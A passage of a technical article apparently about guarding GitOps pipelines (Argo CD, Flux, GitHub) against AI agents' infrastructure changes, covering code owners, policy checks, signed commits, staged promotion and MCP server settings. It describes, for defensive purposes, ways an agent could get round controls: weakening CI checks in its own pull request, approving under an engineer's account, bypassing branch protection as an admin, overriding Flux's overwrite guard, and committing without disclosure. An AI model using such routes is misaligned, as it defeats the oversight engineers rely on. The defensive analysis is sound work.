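- Git serves as the agents' memory. An agent commits its analysis of an incident, and the next agent to meet a similar one can resolve it faster.
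- The repository can also hold the definitions of the agents themselves, so a team can rebuild them in the same way as the rest of the cluster.

Akuity's Hong Wang makes a similar argument for Argo CD in an interview with TFiR. An agent that edits YAML in Git doesn't have to learn each vendor's interface, and it uses the same files as the engineers.

If an agent commits a wrong explanation of an incident, the next agent that uses the repository as memory may rely on it, so these explanations need review as much as the manifests do.

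Critics object to the amount of review this takes. A workshop abstract from PlatformCon says people become the bottleneck because they have to interpret each alert, write the fix and get it approved. It proposes putting agents into the control loop and claims a 73% reduction in routine work, but doesn't explain how that figure was measured.

Review can also be too slow in an incident. HelixML's alert gave four days' warning, so the post's author had time to merge the change. He acknowledges that a volume that fills up in 20 minutes leaves no time for this, and that a pull request nobody reads for three days doesn't help either. He also considers the approach less useful for unfamiliar faults, where the agent has to read logs and inspect Pods.

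A third problem is that people can approve changes without reading them. HelixML's author needs ten seconds to review a one-line change, which is long enough to see that a number has changed but not to find out whether checkout can run with the new value. The exchange at Blended Labs also suggests that a series of good proposals can make a reviewer less careful about the next one.

### How often teams merge agents' infrastructure changes

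Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests in public GitHub repositories from January 2025 to May 2026. All of them changed files for Terraform or similar tools, which did not include Argo CD or Flux. The researchers searched the pull requests and every commit for traces of agents. Pull requests with traces only in the commits ("silent") were 2.6 times as common as those that an agent had opened or that openly named one ("disclosed").

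| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Merge rate compared with people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no agent trace) | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Automation programs | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

The comparison in the last column also adjusts for size, tool and month. Silent agents have the highest overall merge rate because developers use them in repositories that merge most pull requests. People's own pull requests are merged 86.2% of the time there, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Automation programs such as Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, have a low merge rate mostly because newer versions replace some proposals before they are merged.

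The figures support the objection about review load. Agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, and a typical one is about four times as long as a person's.

Merge rates are a weaker measure of quality, because somebody may accept a change without reading it closely. Barrak and colleagues also compared 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests for wasteful settings, such as logs that nobody ever deletes. Agents introduced at least one such setting in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. However, 24.1% of agents' additions to existing infrastructure widened somebody's permissions, which is a reason to review those additions more closely.

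The study didn't follow the changes after merging, and there seems to be no published figure for how often teams revert agents' infrastructure changes.

### Branch protection and code owners

A protected branch accepts commits only under conditions the team sets. On GitHub, the team can require a pull request, a number of approvals and passing checks. Such a rule would have rejected the push at 12:15 on 29 June if it had covered the account the agent was using. By default, administrators can bypass GitHub's classic branch protection, so an agent using an administrator's login may be able to as well.

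The agent should have its own account. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but an agent that uses an engineer's account could approve a colleague's. The team should also turn on the setting that cancels approvals when new commits arrive. Otherwise the agent could add a change after the reviewer has approved the pull request.

A code owners file names the people who must approve changes to particular folders, if the branch protection rule requires their review:

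```
/apps/            @webshop/developers
/apps/checkout/   @webshop/payments
/clusters/        @webshop/platform
/.github/         @webshop/platform
```

If several lines match a file, GitHub uses the last one, so the payments team has to approve the new memory limit. In this repository, the `clusters` folder holds the Applications or Kustomizations, the kind of object that the agent removed at Blended Labs. The last line covers the `.github` folder, which holds the automated checks. GitHub normally runs these checks as they appear in the pull request, so without an owner for that folder, an agent could weaken a check in the same pull request that the check should stop.

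### Checks on rendered manifests

A schema check tests whether Kubernetes would accept a manifest's structure. Flux (2026) introduced a tool for this, Flux Schema, because a manifest with a misspelled field can reach the main branch and fail only when Flux applies it. Flux Schema checks every field against the definitions for the relevant version of Kubernetes and also evaluates the extra rules attached to custom kinds of objects.

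The check should run on the finished manifests, after Kustomize or Helm has produced them:

```
kustomize build ./clusters/production | flux schema validate --verbose
```

An agent can run the same command before it commits, without cluster credentials, and fix any errors it reports. The project also offers agents a searchable catalogue of the definitions. In the project's own test, an agent got one of four tasks right from memory and all four with the catalogue. Four tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, but they covered recently released kinds of objects, where an agent's memory is likely to be out of date.

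A schema check would catch `replica: 3` in checkout's manifest, because the field's name is `replicas`. It would not catch `128Mi`, which is a valid amount of memory, and it would not have prevented the outage of 29 June, because the files were still valid after the agent removed a whole block.

Those two mistakes need policy checks, which test whether a change is acceptable to the team. Kyverno and Conftest are two tools that can run such rules in a pipeline. The web shop could render the manifests from before and after the pull request, compare them and require a person's approval if:

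- a memory limit falls by more than half
- a storage claim, a namespace, a custom resource definition, an Application or a Kustomization disappears

Comparing rendered manifests also shows which resources a change affects. If the agent edits one line in a Kustomize base that all five regions share, the Git diff shows only that line, while the rendered comparison shows five changed Deployments.

### Signed commits

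A signature on a commit shows that the holder of a particular key made it. If the controller accepts only certain keys, a stolen password for the Git host is not enough to deploy a change.

In Argo CD, a team lists the accepted keys in the AppProject, and an application whose source fails the check can't sync. Every criterion that covers an application has to pass. The policy for each group of repositories has a mode, which can be `none`, `head` or `strict`. The `head` mode checks the commit that Argo CD is about to apply, and `strict` also checks the earlier history.

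According to Red Hat, Argo CD's older signature check ignored previous commits, so it could let unsigned ones through. If an AI agent pushed an unsigned change to a memory limit and a developer then pushed a signed commit, Argo CD would apply both.

Flux can check signatures on the newest commit, a tag or both, depending on the GitRepository's `verify` field. If the check fails, Flux keeps using the last revision that passed.

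Signature checks can also block a good change. GitHub warns that its "rebase and merge" option adds commits to the branch without signature verification, because GitHub has no access to the author's key. If a team merges a revert this way, a controller that requires signatures rejects it and the outage continues. GitHub signs ordinary merge commits made on its website with its own key, but that signature shows only that GitHub performed the merge. If the controller trusts this key, the team has to rely on the branch's approval rules to keep out unauthorized changes.

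Signature checks protect much less when a trusted key is on the agent's machine, because the agent's mistaken commits then have valid signatures. Blended Labs' agent was working with its user's consent, so the bad commit might well have been signed with the user's key.

### Limits on what an application may deploy

A team can also limit what a bad commit can do once the controller has accepted it. In Argo CD, the AppProject lists the permitted repositories, destinations and kinds of object. This extract restricts checkout's project to one namespace on one cluster:

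```yaml
kind: AppProject
spec:
  destinations:
  - name: production
    namespace: shop
  clusterResourceWhitelist: []
  namespaceResourceBlacklist:
  - group: networking.k8s.io
    kind: NetworkPolicy
```

The empty list forbids every cluster-scoped object, such as a ClusterRoleBinding that widens the agent's permissions. The last entry forbids NetworkPolicies, so the agent couldn't cut checkout off from its database by committing one. The memory limit would still be applied, because checkout's Deployment has to be allowed.

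The controller's permissions also limit what a commit can do. Argo CD normally applies manifests with its own broad permissions, but its impersonation feature lets it use a service account that the team chooses for each destination. InfoQ (2026) reports that this feature has moved to beta and covers syncs, deletions and log viewing. A Flux Kustomization has a `serviceAccountName` field for the same purpose. If checkout's account has no permission to delete storage claims, the controller can't prune the checkout-reports claim after a commit removes it from Git, so the reports remain.

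### Staged promotion

The five regions failed together because they all followed the same files. With staged promotion, a change reaches a test cluster first, then one region, and then the others. Each stage has its own folder or follows its own Git revision, and another commit moves the change to the next stage. Akuity's Kargo automates these steps.

The wait between stages has to include the conditions that would expose the fault. If the web shop promoted the agent's commit every 30 minutes from 05:00, every region could have it by about 07:30, and each health check would pass because few customers would be awake. If the commit had to stay in one region for a full working day, payments would fail only there. With equal traffic in each region, four out of five customers would be unaffected.

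Staging also slows down good changes. An urgent security patch or a revert shouldn't have to wait a day in each region, so the team needs a faster route for them. If the agent can also use that route, staging offers no protection against its mistakes.

### Commit size and authorship

The 12:15 commit at Blended Labs made two unrelated changes. Reverting it restores the root configuration but also removes arc's new timeout. The agent's commit to checkout also combined two changes, a memory limit and a new ConfigMap that a later commit depended on. If each change had its own commit, an engineer could revert the memory limit without removing the ConfigMap.

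This has to apply to pull requests too, because many teams use squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Separate commits on the agent's branch don't help after that. Agents' long pull requests make this harder. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the median silent-agent pull request touches eight files, compared with four for people.

Some edits form a single change even though different tools apply them. HelixML gives the example of raising an autoscaler's maximum from 10 replicas to 25 and the maximum number of nodes from 5 to 10. If an engineer later reverts only the node change, the autoscaler can request Pods that the cluster has no room for.

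The commit should also record that an agent took part. Flux's rules for contributors to its own code forbid agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` or `Co-authored-by` line, because only a person can certify the legal statement that a sign-off stands for. Contributors should instead disclose the agent and model in an `Assisted-by` line. A web shop could adopt the same convention for its configuration, so that after an incident an engineer could search the history for every commit a particular agent helped write. The silent agents in the GitHub data suggest that disclosure won't be reliable unless a check requires it.

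### What the Flux and Argo CD tool servers let an agent do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, which the agent calls by name. Flux (2025) announced an experimental MCP server for Flux, and Argo CD also has an official server. Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server Tools* documents the Flux server, and Glama's directory entry *argocd-mcp* summarises the Argo CD server.

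| | Flux server | Argo CD server |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Objects, logs, events, processor and memory use, documentation | Clusters, projects, Applications, their events, objects and manifests |
| Previews | Difference between a manifest and the cluster | Dry run of a sync |
| Writes | Applies, patches and deletes objects; suspends, resumes and triggers reconciliation; installs Flux | Creates, updates, deletes and syncs Applications |

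None of the tools in these lists writes to Git, so when an agent uses them to change the cluster, it makes the change outside Git. An agent that has only these servers needs separate access to the Git host to open a pull request.

Flux Operator's tools for applying and patching won't change an object that Flux manages unless the agent sets a parameter called `overwrite`. The agent can set this itself, so the check is more a reminder than a barrier. The documentation lists no such parameter for the delete tool, so an agent could delete checkout-reports without a warning.

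According to the same documentation, Flux reverts patches to fields in its manifest at the next reconciliation but keeps patches to other fields. If the agent adds `LOG_LEVEL` with kubectl, Flux removes it, but if the agent uses the patch tool, the variable stays. This is probably because the server writes under a field manager name that Flux doesn't associate with manual edits.

The preview tool is the most useful for an agent that commits to Git. It runs a server-side dry run of the finished manifests, including Flux's own changes to them, and lists each object that Flux would create, update or delete. Before the 12:15 commit, a complete preview should have listed the `flux-system` Kustomization as a deletion. The memory tool is less helpful for choosing a memory limit because it relies on the Kubernetes metrics server, which keeps only recent values. An agent that calls it at night sees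 only night-time use.

Both servers have a read-only mode that is off by default. Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server Configuration* recommends read-only mode for production, which matters because the documented in-cluster installation gives the server full administrator permissions. The page's list of tools that this mode disables leaves out the patch and install tools, so a team should check that those are disabled too before relying on it. ControlPlane, the company where Prodan works, offers customers a separate build that, according to its documentation, can't change the cluster whatever permissions it has.

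Limiting the server's Kubernetes account is a second safeguard, but it conflicts with the preview tool. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for a real change. An account that can preview a patch to checkout can therefore also apply the patch, and only the server's read-only mode prevents that.

Glama's listing for the Argo CD MCP server includes a read-only setting, `MCP_READ_ONLY`, and a required API token. The agent can do only what the token permits, so a token for investigating faults should allow only reading.

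Flux's instructions for agents follow this division. An agent debugging a live cluster connects to the MCP server in read-only mode, and one auditing a repository works on local files without access to the cluster. An agent set up this way could read checkout's logs and events, which HelixML's agent could not, but would still have to propose every change as a pull request.
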